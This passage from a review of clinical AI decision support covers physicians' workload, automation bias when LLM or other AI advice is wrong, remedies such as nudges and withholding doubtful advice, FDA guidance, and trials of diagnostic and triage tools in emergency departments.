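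Three of the 21 studies tested other kinds of decision support, with mixed results. In a simulation with 32 paediatric physicians, a tool called PedsGuide cut ratings of mental demand from 11.8 to 6.3. In another, 44 doctors and nurses managing massive blood transfusions rated their workload at 57.1 with software and 64.5 with paper instructions. But when a paediatric ED introduced an AI system that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, workload ratings rose from 43 to 57.

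The sepsis study compared ratings before and after the system arrived, so other changes in the department could have contributed to the rise. The contrast still fits AHRQ's distinction between pushed and pulled information. A guide for a task that clinicians are already doing can save them from remembering the steps, while an alert gives them something extra to deal with. An LLM that physicians consult when they choose would be more like the guide, but they would also have to check its answers. Gong and colleagues call this checking "verification burden", and no study in their review measured it with a validated questionnaire.

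In *AI-driven mental health decision support linked to clinician resilience and preparedness*, mental health clinicians assessed some patients with an AI-generated report prepared in advance and others with the usual referral information. They rated their load at 3.5 with the report and 3.9 without it, on a scale from 0 to 6. The largest differences were in mental demand, feeling hurried and negative feelings about the assessment. An ED summary might help similarly, although an emergency physician has less time to read it and more patients to keep in mind.

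The physicians who used Prof. Valmed may have finished sooner because they had less to search for and remember, or because they accepted its answer without much thought, so their speed is not good evidence of lower load. Their average confidence rose from 39% to 57%, while their accuracy reached only 33%. A workload questionnaire could not separate the two explanations either, since accepting an answer takes little effort. To separate them, researchers also need to check whether physicians notice wrong advice, as *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* did by planting errors in the advice.

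## Experiments on over-reliance when the AI is wrong

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team in Lahore, Pakistan, ran another trial with physicians trained in AI, this time to see what they do when the model's advice is wrong.

### Errors planted in half the cases

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six vignettes in 75 minutes. Each case came with a GPT-4o recommendation, which they could read or ignore, and they could also use their usual resources. The researchers randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive sound recommendations for all six cases and the other half to receive recommendations with errors planted in three of the six.

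According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should have been able to identify them. In the dizzy woman's case, such an error might be that a normal head-impulse response suggests an inner-ear problem, when it actually suggests a stroke, and the wrong sentence would read as smoothly as the correct one.

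Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each came from. *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025) sets out the scoring scheme, which was much the same as the one in Goh's trial.

| | Sound advice in all six cases | Errors in three of the six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (interval 8.3 to 19.7) |
| First-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (interval 10.0 to 26.6) |

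Simple subtraction gives smaller differences of 11.6 and 14.4 points, both inside the intervals. The larger figures come from the trial's statistical model. An adjustment of a few points isn't surprising with only 22 physicians in each group.

These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the three sound cases, the fall on the flawed cases was twice as large, at about 28 points. Under that assumption, physicians given flawed advice still chose the right diagnosis in between 54% and 62% of the flawed cases, so they caught or ignored many of the errors. The assumption may be wrong, because a physician who notices one bad recommendation may start to distrust the good ones and do worse on the sound cases too.

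About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so some never saw the errors. If the other 30% were unaffected, the fall among those who read the flawed advice would be closer to 40 points than 28.

Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. In the team's earlier trial, physicians with similar training scored 42.6% without an LLM, while physicians in this trial scored 73.3% even though the LLM's advice contained errors in half their cases. The trials had different participants and perhaps cases of different difficulty, so the comparison is only suggestive, but physicians with a lot to gain from an LLM may still benefit from one that makes many mistakes.

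An error in every second case is also far more than a hospital would accept, and it gives physicians a chance to become suspicious. They would have little reason to check a tool that is wrong once in fifty cases, so each rare error could have a larger effect than the trial found.

### Wrong advice in other tasks

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment led by Dratsch in which radiologists did much worse. The 27 participants read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a breast image looks. They saw suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

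| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced readers lost 37 points and the least experienced lost 60. The difference from Qazi's trial may be partly due to the task. A vignette contains facts that can contradict the advice, such as a blood result that doesn't fit the diagnosis, while a radiologist choosing between neighbouring categories has only the image and their own judgement of it. These radiologists also saw a suggestion with every image, whereas Qazi's physicians could choose not to read theirs.

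The mammogram study compares wrong suggestions with right ones but, like Qazi's trial, does not measure accuracy without AI. A simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals included that baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that wrong recommendations reduced accuracy significantly below the baseline, while correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as probable. The latter figure probably refers to odds, because a tenfold rise in probability would only be possible if participants were right less than 10% of the time without AI.

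The review adds that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. In an ED, a clinician can check a retrieval tool's claim about the dizzy woman's new dose by opening one letter, but checking a suggestion that she has an inner-ear disorder requires performing the eye examination and reading it correctly. Clinicians may therefore over-rely most on the suggestions that would help most if they were right.

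### Whether haste makes it worse

Qazi's physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. Emergency physicians have less, and people in a hurry seem likely to check advice less before accepting it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 28 pathology specialists, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience.

The participants looked at 20 images of tissue and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds for half of the images. The estimates, including the errors, came from a real AI, which was accurate on about half the images and substantially wrong on many of the rest.

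Rosbach and colleagues counted cases of automation bias using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. If a pathologist estimates more than 25% when the true share is lower, the laboratory may run a test that misses a mutation. An estimate counted as automation bias if the participant's first estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the AI's estimate was on the wrong side, and the participant then switched to the AI's side.

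In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, the AI moved a participant from the right side of the decision threshold to the wrong one. In another 29, it moved a participant from the wrong side to the right one. Participants who changed sides with the AI were therefore more often wrong than right, even though estimates became more accurate on average. Without a time limit, the average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 with the AI.

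The 7% is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the participant's first answer was wrong. The rate must have been higher among estimates where a correct first answer was followed by wrong advice. However, some participants whose first estimate was close to 25% would have moved to the other side of it on a second look without any AI, and the experiment had no group that made a second estimate unaided.

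Automation bias occurred 19 times with the time limit and 19 times without it. The errors in those cases were larger under time pressure, averaging 27.8 percentage points against 19.4. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, though not more frequent. But they did not test the difference in error size statistically, and it could easily be due to chance, since each average comes from only 19 estimates that varied widely.

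The experiment measured how strongly participants relied on the AI. The score divides the distance a participant moved from their first estimate by that distance plus the distance remaining between their final estimate and the AI's. For example, someone who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% moved 10 points with 10 left, for a score of 10/20, or 0.5. Scores range from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for copying it. The average rose from 0.48 without the time limit to 0.54 with it, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.017).

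That rise is small, and part of it may not reflect reliance. The measure ignores direction, so a participant who moved away from the AI's estimate also scores above 0. Estimates made in ten seconds are probably more erratic, which would raise the score even if participants did not rely more on the AI.

According to Rosbach and colleagues' summary of earlier research, some studies found that people depend more on automation under time pressure, while others found that they depend on it less. Time pressure probably makes people rely on a tool somewhat more, but there is little evidence that it leads them to accept more wrong answers. A ten-second countdown is also a poor imitation of the pressure in an ED, which comes from other patients.

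### Making physicians think first

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when an LLM's explanation came first. Designers could ask physicians for their own diagnosis before showing them the AI's.

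That finding seems to conflict with Everett's trial, which did not plant errors and found that physicians who saw the AI's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two results are compatible if the order affects how much physicians defer to the AI, because deference helps when the advice is mostly good and hurts when it is bad. A hospital choosing between the two orders would need to know how often its tool is wrong and whether its physicians have time to write down a diagnosis before seeing the AI's analysis.

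### Warning lights

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a different remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians trained to use AI six vignettes with optional advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time, every physician received advice with errors in three of the six. A random half also received a "nudge", a change in how the software presented the advice that left them free to use it as they liked.

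The nudge had two parts. At the top of the panel, the physician saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical test questions, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Beside each recommendation was a confidence rating with a coloured light. To set the colour, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the researchers had three LLMs rate their confidence in the recommendation and took the average:

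- **Red:** the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- **Orange:** the average was above it but below 100%.
- **Green:** all three models were 100% confident.

If ChatGPT's usual accuracy was 85%, ratings of 90, 80 and 70 would turn the light red because they average 80. Ratings of 100, 100 and 97 would turn it orange, as would three ratings of 86.

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than those without it (interval 1.4 to 13.9). The interval ranges from a trivial benefit to one about as large as the fall in the first trial. Because physicians received the reminder and the lights together, the trial cannot show whether the reminder contributed to the benefit.

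The errors in this study may also have been easier for the lights to flag than errors in a hospital would be. The researchers inserted them deliberately, so a model rating the altered advice could detect that it did not fit the case. When a model makes its own mistake, other models trained on similar text may make the same one and rate it highly. GPT-5.1 both supplied the advice and served as one of the three raters, which makes shared mistakes more likely. If the raters shared a mistake, the physician would see a wrong recommendation with an orange or even a green light, and might trust the recommendation more than with no light.

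*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explaining an AI's output does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong recommendations.

### Withholding doubtful advice

Software that can detect when its advice is doubtful could withhold it. Engineers call this selective prediction. They have mostly evaluated it with simulations, which assume that a clinician who gets no advice decides as they would if the AI did not exist.

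In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of them in hospital medicine. The clinicians read real cases of acute respiratory failure, a dangerous form of breathlessness that also brings many patients to EDs. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease, each with its own standard treatment. The AI scored each disease separately, from 0 to 100.

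All 259 clinicians treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For three of those six, at least one of the AI's scores was likely to mislead. A random 125 of the clinicians saw every score. For the other 134, the software replaced the misleading scores with a message that "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to tick a box confirming that the message did not mean the patient was free of the disease.

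The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's score was misleading.

| | No AI | Misleading score shown | Misleading score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the disease whom clinicians treated for it | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the disease whom clinicians did not treat for it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores recovered part of the lost accuracy, and the remaining gap between 55% and 62% could be due to chance. Withholding them also eliminated the unnecessary treatment that the misleading scores had caused. But clinicians left the disease untreated in 42% of patients who had one, compared with 31% when they had no AI.

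The paper's title continues "but Increases False Negatives", which is true only in comparison with having no AI. Clinicians missed about as many patients when they saw the misleading scores (41%) as when the scores were withheld. Withholding bad advice therefore did no additional harm, but clinicians still missed more patients than they did without AI.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took a missing AI score as a sign that the disease was absent, despite the box they had ticked. The diseases whose scores remained visible may also have come to mind more easily. In the dizzy woman's case, the AI might rate an inner-ear disorder and a drug effect as likely and leave the judgment about stroke to the physician. He would then see two plausible explanations but no score for the dangerous one.

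The order of the cases might explain some of the decline. The three cases without AI always came first, and clinicians may have been more careful at the start of an online survey than at the end. That would affect both AI groups, so the comparison between showing and withholding remains sound.

The increase in missed patients was 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision support at work and 2 points among those who had. People may learn from experience what a deferral means. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, age and profession.

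In the experiment, the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and used them to choose which of the software's scores to withhold. They withheld incorrect scores, along with a few correct ones for realism. A real product does not have the correct diagnoses, so it must estimate which of its outputs are wrong, and it will show some incorrect advice and withhold some that is correct.

### How often a tool can be wrong before it does harm

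A tool that is sometimes wrong can still be worth using if its good advice helps enough. Let *g* be the number of points that correct advice adds to a physician's score, compared with no advice. Let *d* be how many points lower the physician scores with wrong advice than with correct advice, and let *e* be the share of cases in which the advice is wrong. Correct advice adds *g* points, and wrong advice adds *g* − *d*, which is negative if *d* is the larger. The average gain is

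(1 − *e*) × *g* + *e* × (*g* − *d*) = *g* − *e* × *d*

and it reaches zero when *e* = *g*/*d*.

If the whole 14-point fall in Qazi's first trial came from the flawed half of the cases, *d* is about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't be used to estimate *g*. If we assume *g* is 5 points, the gain disappears at an error rate of 5/28, or about 18%.

| Share of advice that is wrong | Average gain in points |
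|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0 |
| 5% | 3.6 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 18% | 0.0 |
| 30% | −3.4 |

The break-even error rate depends heavily on *g*, the gain from correct advice. It is 7% with the 2-point gain from Goh's trial, 35% with Everett's gain of about 10 points, and 98% with the 27.5-point gain from the Pakistan trial. The last rate is so high because physicians who score poorly on their own have little to lose from bad advice. All three gains slightly understate *g*, since the models in those trials made some mistakes.

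The value of *d* is also uncertain. Doubling the ends of the trial's interval gives a range of about 17 to 39 points for *d*. If *g* is 5, the break-even rate is between 13% and 30%.

The formula also assumes that a model's natural errors mislead physicians as much as the planted errors did. They might mislead them less, because a model is more likely to be wrong about hard cases, and following a wrong suggestion does little harm if the physician would have missed the diagnosis anyway. In the Boston test, o1's list at triage missed the diagnosis in 33% of patients, well above 18%, but the internists missed it in more.

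Physicians' behaviour would probably also change with the error rate. They might check a tool less if it were rarely wrong, which would raise *d*, but they would stop reading it if it were often wrong, which would shrink both the gain and the harm. A warning system can also change *d* and the break-even rate. If all of the 7.6-point benefit of Qazi's nudge came from the three flawed cases, it was worth about 15 points in each. Subtracting that from *d* leaves 13 and raises the break-even rate to about 39%. This estimate combines two trials with different models and ignores any good advice that physicians rejected because of a red light.

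The formula's largest simplification is that it weights every point equally. A physician gains points for listing sensible alternatives when a patient's illness was never in doubt, and loses points for sending home a patient with a stroke. A tool could therefore raise the average score while increasing the number of missed strokes, much as the pathologists' AI improved their estimates but led them to the wrong side of the threshold. Before using such a formula to choose a tool, a hospital would need to measure harm to patients instead of points, and do a separate calculation for the diagnoses that clinicians must not miss.

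### Loss of skill

These experiments measure how physicians respond to wrong advice from AI. Months of good advice might also do harm if physicians lose the ability to diagnose without it.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a Polish study of doctors who had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths. When these doctors worked without the AI, they found fewer growths than they had before it was introduced. The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain some of the decline.

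The review *Large language models in emergency medicine education* describes a concern more than a measured loss of skill. It cites opinion papers and surveys warning that trainees may accept fluent answers too early and get less practice at forming their own list of diagnoses. The concern is reasonable because trainees build their schemas through that practice. But the colonoscopy result may not carry over to emergency diagnosis. Spotting a growth on a screen is a single visual skill that doctors repeat many times a day, while emergency diagnosis requires many skills, only some of which an LLM assists with.

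### What US regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats automation bias as a reason to regulate some decision support more strictly. In 2016, Congress exempted certain software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA currently interprets that exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), legally nonbinding guidance that it issued on January 6 and reissued on January 29.

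Software must meet four criteria to be exempt. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as a heart tracing. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results and published guidelines. It must offer clinicians recommendations without replacing or directing their judgement. It must also let clinicians independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

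The FDA recommends that developers meet the last criterion by stating in plain language who the software is for, what information it needs, how it works and how well it did in testing. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient and put the most relevant information first to avoid overload.

FDA does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have enough time to review the reasons for its recommendations. The 2022 version of the guidance had a similar rule under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), another law firm's analysis, concludes that moving the rule did not change FDA's overall approach and that the agency has still not defined when a decision is time-critical.

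That leaves the status of emergency software uncertain. At an online meeting for industry in March, recorded in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. He also said that an LLM product could qualify for exemption if it lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations. The agency's examples show roughly which software it considers a device.

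| Software | FDA's position |
|---|---|
| A summary of the patient's record | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
| A differential diagnosis from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, for a clinician to review and finalise | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules, even if the software gives a single diagnosis because the alternatives are highly improbable |
| A prediction of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours | Device |
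| A recommended course of care for acute back pain after an injury | Device |
| An alarm for stroke or sepsis | Device |

A tool that summarised the cardiologist's letter for the dizzy woman's physician would probably be exempt, while a stroke alarm would be a device. A list of diagnoses that included stroke would fall somewhere between the two, because the decision it informs is urgent if she is having a stroke, and nobody knows whether she is when the physician opens the list.

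In its guidance, FDA states as fact that automation bias increases when a situation requires urgent action, citing one source, a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. The pathology experiment only partly supports the claim. The rule still has a reasonable basis, because a clinician with no time to check the advice cannot catch its errors, whether or not haste also makes them more trusting.

The assumption that clinicians who *can* review the reasons will do so is harder to defend. Qazi's physicians had training, other resources and more than 12 minutes per case, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The FDA may ask a developer for usability testing if it doubts that clinicians can review the software's recommendations independently, but it has no specific advice on what that testing should involve. A developer could test directly whether clinicians do review them by including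 some advice it knows to be wrong and counting how often they notice.

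## Trials and use in working emergency departments

*Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses* (Hautz, Marcin and colleagues, 2025) reports DDX-BRO, a trial of Isabel Pro in emergency medicine. Isabel Pro suggests differential diagnoses to physicians, and its design predates LLMs. To the researchers' knowledge, DDX-BRO was the first randomised trial of such software's effect on diagnostic error in emergency medicine. Hautz led both this trial and the Swiss study that compared ED diagnoses with later hospital diagnoses.

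### Four Swiss departments, with and without Isabel

The four EDs ranged from a university hospital in Bern to two community hospitals. Between June 2022 and June 2023, physicians in each department alternated between using Isabel and providing usual care, over six periods. The researchers drew lots to assign each department to one of two schedules. Because every department used both approaches, differences between hospitals were unlikely to be mistaken for an effect of the software.

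The trial included adults with abdominal pain, unexplained fever, fainting, or vague symptoms such as weakness or dizziness. These complaints have many possible causes and less settled diagnostic routines than chest pain, so the researchers expected a list of possible diagnoses to be especially useful. They excluded patients who arrived in immediate danger, were pregnant, could not go through the consent procedure, had a known illness that was getting worse, or came with a diagnosis from another doctor. Of 15,845 patients screened, 13,646 did not meet the criteria, and the main analysis covered 1,204. The dizzy woman could have taken part, but only a tenth of the patients had vague symptoms like hers, while nearly two-thirds had abdominal pain.

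During an Isabel period, a nurse entered the patient's basic details and main complaint. A resident took the history, examined the patient, typed in the relevant findings and received a list of possible diagnoses before deciding on further tests. Study nurses checked whether residents had used the software and, if necessary, reminded them at least twice per patient. With these reminders, which residents would not get on an ordinary shift, they skipped Isabel for only 40 of 559 patients.

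Reviewing every chart in full would have been a huge task, so the trial used a composite measure that counted a patient if any of these events occurred: death, unscheduled medical care or a changed diagnosis within 14 days, or an unexpected move from a ward to intensive care within 24 hours. The staff who assessed these events did not know which patients' physicians had used Isabel. In the table, an odds ratio below 1 favours the software.

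| | With Isabel (559 patients) | Usual care (645 patients) | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the four events | 18% | 18% | 0.96 (0.71 to 1.30) |
| Changed diagnosis | 7% | 9% | 0.73 (0.47 to 1.13) |
| Unscheduled care | 12% | 11% | 1.21 (0.84 to 1.74) |
| Death | 2 patients | 3 patients | Too few to compare |
| Unexpected intensive care | None | 1 patient | Too few to compare |

Isabel had no visible effect on the overall measure and no clear effect on tests, costs or length of stay. It also had little effect on the diagnoses that physicians recorded when patients left the ED. Physicians listed no alternative to the main diagnosis in 79% of cases with Isabel and 78% without it. Residents may still have considered more possibilities earlier in the visit.

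### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

Two emergency consultants checked the composite measure by reviewing the full charts of 50 patients who had one of the events and 50 who had none. They found a missed opportunity to make the right diagnosis in 54% of the first group and 4% of the second. The measure is clearly related to diagnostic quality, but nearly half the reviewed patients with an event had no missed opportunity. For example, a patient with a correctly diagnosed kidney stone may still come back in pain.

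That limits how far better diagnosis could lower the measure. Among 1,000 patients like these, about 180 would have an event, and about 97 of those 180 would have had a missed opportunity. Hautz and colleagues planned the trial to detect a fall of five percentage points, or 50 patients in 1,000. Isabel would have had to prevent about half of the 97 missed opportunities, and the event as well in each case, to produce a fall that large. A tool that prevented a quarter of the missed opportunities would be well worth having, but this trial would probably not have detected its effect.

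If 18% of patients have an event under usual care, the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.71 to 1.30) corresponds to event rates of roughly 14% to 23% with Isabel. A very large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a moderate benefit or a moderate harm remains possible.

Changed diagnoses, the event that Isabel should affect most directly, were slightly less common with the software, and unscheduled care was slightly more common. Both differences could be due to chance. Patients in the Isabel group did seek unscheduled care more often within seven days (10% against 7%, interval for the odds ratio 1.05 to 2.45), but there was no clear difference at three or 14 days. The researchers tested 16 outcomes statistically, so one result like that could easily arise by chance.

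Women may have benefited more than men. Their diagnoses changed in 7% of cases with Isabel and 13% without it, compared with 7% and 6% for men. The researchers had planned this comparison as exploratory, and the evidence that the sexes differed was weak (P = 0.045). They suggest that women more often have vague symptoms that are hard to diagnose. Another trial would need to confirm the difference before a hospital acted on it.

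Residents in these departments routinely discussed every case with a consultant before the patient left, so Isabel may have had few errors to prevent. Hautz and colleagues also point out that many errors come from failing to collect information, which a list of diagnoses cannot fix.

### Whether the result applies to LLMs

In a University of Bern press release about the trial, *AI cannot prevent misdiagnoses*, Hautz says that "the AI available at the moment will not solve the problem of misdiagnosis". This claim goes beyond the evidence, because the trial tested only one product and LLMs were already widely used when the release came out in February 2025. An LLM could read the patient's notes without a resident typing in the findings, rank the likeliest conditions first and explain why each one fits. The trial paper is more careful and says that newer approaches, such as explanations or a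 structured conversation, might have different effects.

Still, poor suggestions do not seem to have been the main problem. In a 2016 meta-analysis that the researchers cite, Isabel's lists had a pooled accuracy of 89%, the highest of the generators studied. An LLM might produce a shorter and better-ordered list, but its users would lack the same facts, and the same consultant would already catch some of the errors. DDX-BRO therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of LLMs, and more about how easily accurate suggestions can fail to change patients' outcomes.

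The trial's reminders also hid a problem that an LLM would share, which is that doctors may stop using an optional tool partway through a shift. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a prospective trial in which emergency doctors stopped using an accurate AI tool as their shifts went on, and attributes this to exhaustion. The doctors may also have been busier later in the shift, or have decided that the tool was not worth the effort. Whatever the reason, physicians may go without an optional tool when they are most tired and could use the help.

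### A narrower prediction at triage

Taylor and colleagues studied a very different tool, which helps triage nurses decide how urgently a patient needs care. After three EDs in one US health system introduced it, nurses became better at identifying patients who would need critical care, and patients moved through the departments faster. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and analyses its finances. Several of these researchers work for companies in the Danaher group, which owns the tool.

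The software uses what a nurse normally records at triage: the patient's age and sex, complaint, vital signs, known medical problems and means of arrival. From these it predicts three outcomes:

- critical care, meaning intensive care or death in hospital
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of the disposition decision
- admission to hospital

The software then converts the probabilities into an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. It recommends level 1 or 2 for patients with a high enough probability of critical care or surgery, and uses the probability of admission to choose between 3, 4 and 5 for everyone else. The recommendation appears within seconds on the nurse's usual screen, with an explanation, and the nurse can choose a different level.

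The table compares the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The figures for levels 1 and 2 come from subtracting those for the other levels from the total.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 | 22,769 visits (27.3%) | 22,721 visits (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 visits (48.8%) | 36,223 visits (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 visits (23.9%) | 32,300 visits (35.4%) |
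| Median stay in the ED | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The number of high-urgency patients hardly changed. The large shift was from the middle level, where patients typically wait longest, to the low levels, whose patients can often go to a fast-track area that does not need beds. The median stay fell by 19 minutes, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those minutes to the tool after adjusting for other factors.

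In a before-and-after study like this one, anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool. The departments introduced it between May 2021 and April 2023, when the pandemic was still altering who came to hospital. Comparing 180 days with the next 180 also means comparing different seasons. The departments started on different dates, so a bad winter would not fall at the same point in every comparison, but this protects less well against such effects than the random schedules in DDX-BRO.

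The number of visits rose by 9.6%, and Levin and colleagues say faster flow made room for them. But if stays are 5% to 6% shorter, a department can see only about 5% to 7% more patients in the same space, so the tool probably does not explain the whole increase. The extra visits could also partly explain the shorter stays. If more people with minor problems happened to come, the median stay would have fallen even if nobody had worked faster. The researchers' adjustments may have removed some of this effect.

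A hospital could have a financial reason to buy such a tool even if it doesn't improve diagnosis. Levin and colleagues estimate that the three departments' operating margin rose by $12.6 million if most of their costs are fixed, but by $0.9 million if each additional visit costs as much as the average one.

A narrow prediction might succeed where a general list of diagnoses does not. A triage nurse already has to choose an urgency level for every patient, so the recommendation fits an existing decision, and it requires no extra typing. The software can also learn from thousands of examples of each outcome in past records. A physician who receives a list from Isabel has to read it, judge which suggestions are plausible and decide what to do about them, and the list helps only in the few cases where the physician had overlooked something.

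However, the difference in study design could explain some of the contrast. Diagnosis generators had also looked promising in studies that compared physicians' diagnoses before and after they consulted one. Those studies were the basis for the five-point benefit that DDX-BRO was designed to detect but did not find. The evidence described here includes no comparable randomised trial of the triage tool, and shorter stays do not show that physicians missed fewer diagnoses.

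Another study tested only whether software could predict admissions better than nurses. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds* reports that the study covered nearly 50,000 visits and involved more than 500 nurses at seven New York hospitals over two months. A summary by epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that the model was right in 85.4% of cases and the nurses in 81.6%. But about 80% of the patients were not admitted, so predicting "no admission" for everyone would have been right about 80% of the time. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were admitted and the nurses 64.8%, which is a more informative comparison. Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did no better than the model alone. A hospital could use an earlier warning to start looking for a bed, but the study did not test whether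 patients got beds sooner.

### Few tools reach routine use

*Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) reviews 23 studies of AI decision support in EDs published between January 2015 and February 2025. Of the 20 that contributed evidence about real-world evaluation, eight tested a tool live or prospectively and seven used only past records. Of the 18 with enough detail about implementation, only three described a tool in full operation. None of the 23 tested a generative LLM.

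The clearer successes were again narrow. In one study, an alarm that detected heart attacks from heart tracings cut the median time between arrival and reopening the blocked artery from 69 minutes to 61, but a combined measure of deaths and heart complications over the following year did not significantly improve. Another tool helped physicians enter the reason for a scan in a form that software could check. The share of orders that could not be checked fell from 81% to 45%, but physicians changed an order because of the software's advice in only 0.1% of cases.

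Several tools became less accurate in use. One that predicted admissions from triage notes was right 83% of the time in earlier testing but 74% of the time in the department. Two models that predicted which COVID-19 patients would deteriorate also became less accurate. The probability that a model gave a higher risk to a patient who deteriorated than to one who did not fell from 0.91 to 0.85 for one model and from 0.89 to 0.80 for the other, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Patients, treatments and ways of writing notes all change, so a hospital has to keep measuring a tool's accuracy after introducing it. Only three of 20 studies reported any provision for updating the model.

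Saleem and colleagues conclude that successful adoption depended more consistently on a tool's connection to the record system, its fit with clinicians' routines and clinicians' involvement than on accuracy alone. This is plausible, since a tool built into the record saves typing and searching, but the evidence is weak. The reviewers did not grade the studies' quality or test the association statistically. They also cite the same triage-note tool as an example of good integration in one passage and poor integration in another.

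### Why emergency physicians hold back

Earlier research had found that the time needed to enter data discouraged physicians from using diagnosis generators. In *Electronic Diagnostic Support in Emergency Physician Triage*, Sibbald, Abdulla and colleagues (2022) removed that obstacle at a teaching hospital in Hamilton, Canada, where a physician helps with triage and sees 12 to 15 patients an hour. During the last hour of a physician's triage shift, a research associate typed the nurse's notes into Isabel, a diagnosis generator, and gave the physician its list of possible diagnoses on a tablet before the physician met each patient. The team, which included Norman, Monteiro and Sherbino from the McMaster group, then interviewed 13 physicians, one of them twice.

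Most physicians were still reluctant. Nine judged the software by its suggestions, many of which seemed irrelevant. One physician described a 25-year-old with abdominal pain for whom the software suggested intestinal ischaemia, a loss of blood supply to the bowel. The physician said a patient with that condition would look so ill that staff would notice within seconds. Physicians also assumed the list ran from most to least likely, and lost confidence in it when an improbable disease appeared near the top.

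They disagreed about when a list would be most useful. Some thought that seeing it before they met the patient would anchor them, while others thought it would keep them from settling too early on one idea.

All 13 made comments that the researchers grouped under the heading "Who benefits? Not me". They could see the software helping trainees or less experienced colleagues but found it hard to imagine making an error that it would correct. Their doubts are weak evidence that they would not benefit, because Hautz's earlier study found no link between physicians' confidence and their errors. But DDX-BRO later found no clear benefit from the same software, so their doubts about this tool may have been justified. Junior clinicians may not find such tools easier to use, either. In a study of 12 Australian EDs that Saleem and colleagues describe, less experienced clinicians had more trouble interpreting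 an AI tool for chest pain.

The physicians were happy for the software to take information from the patient's record, but they did not want its list to go into the record. One worried about being held liable if a patient came to harm from a condition the software had listed and the physician had dismissed. A long list adds to this concern because the physician may later have to explain each remote possibility. To protect themselves, physicians might order tests for diseases they do not believe the patient has.

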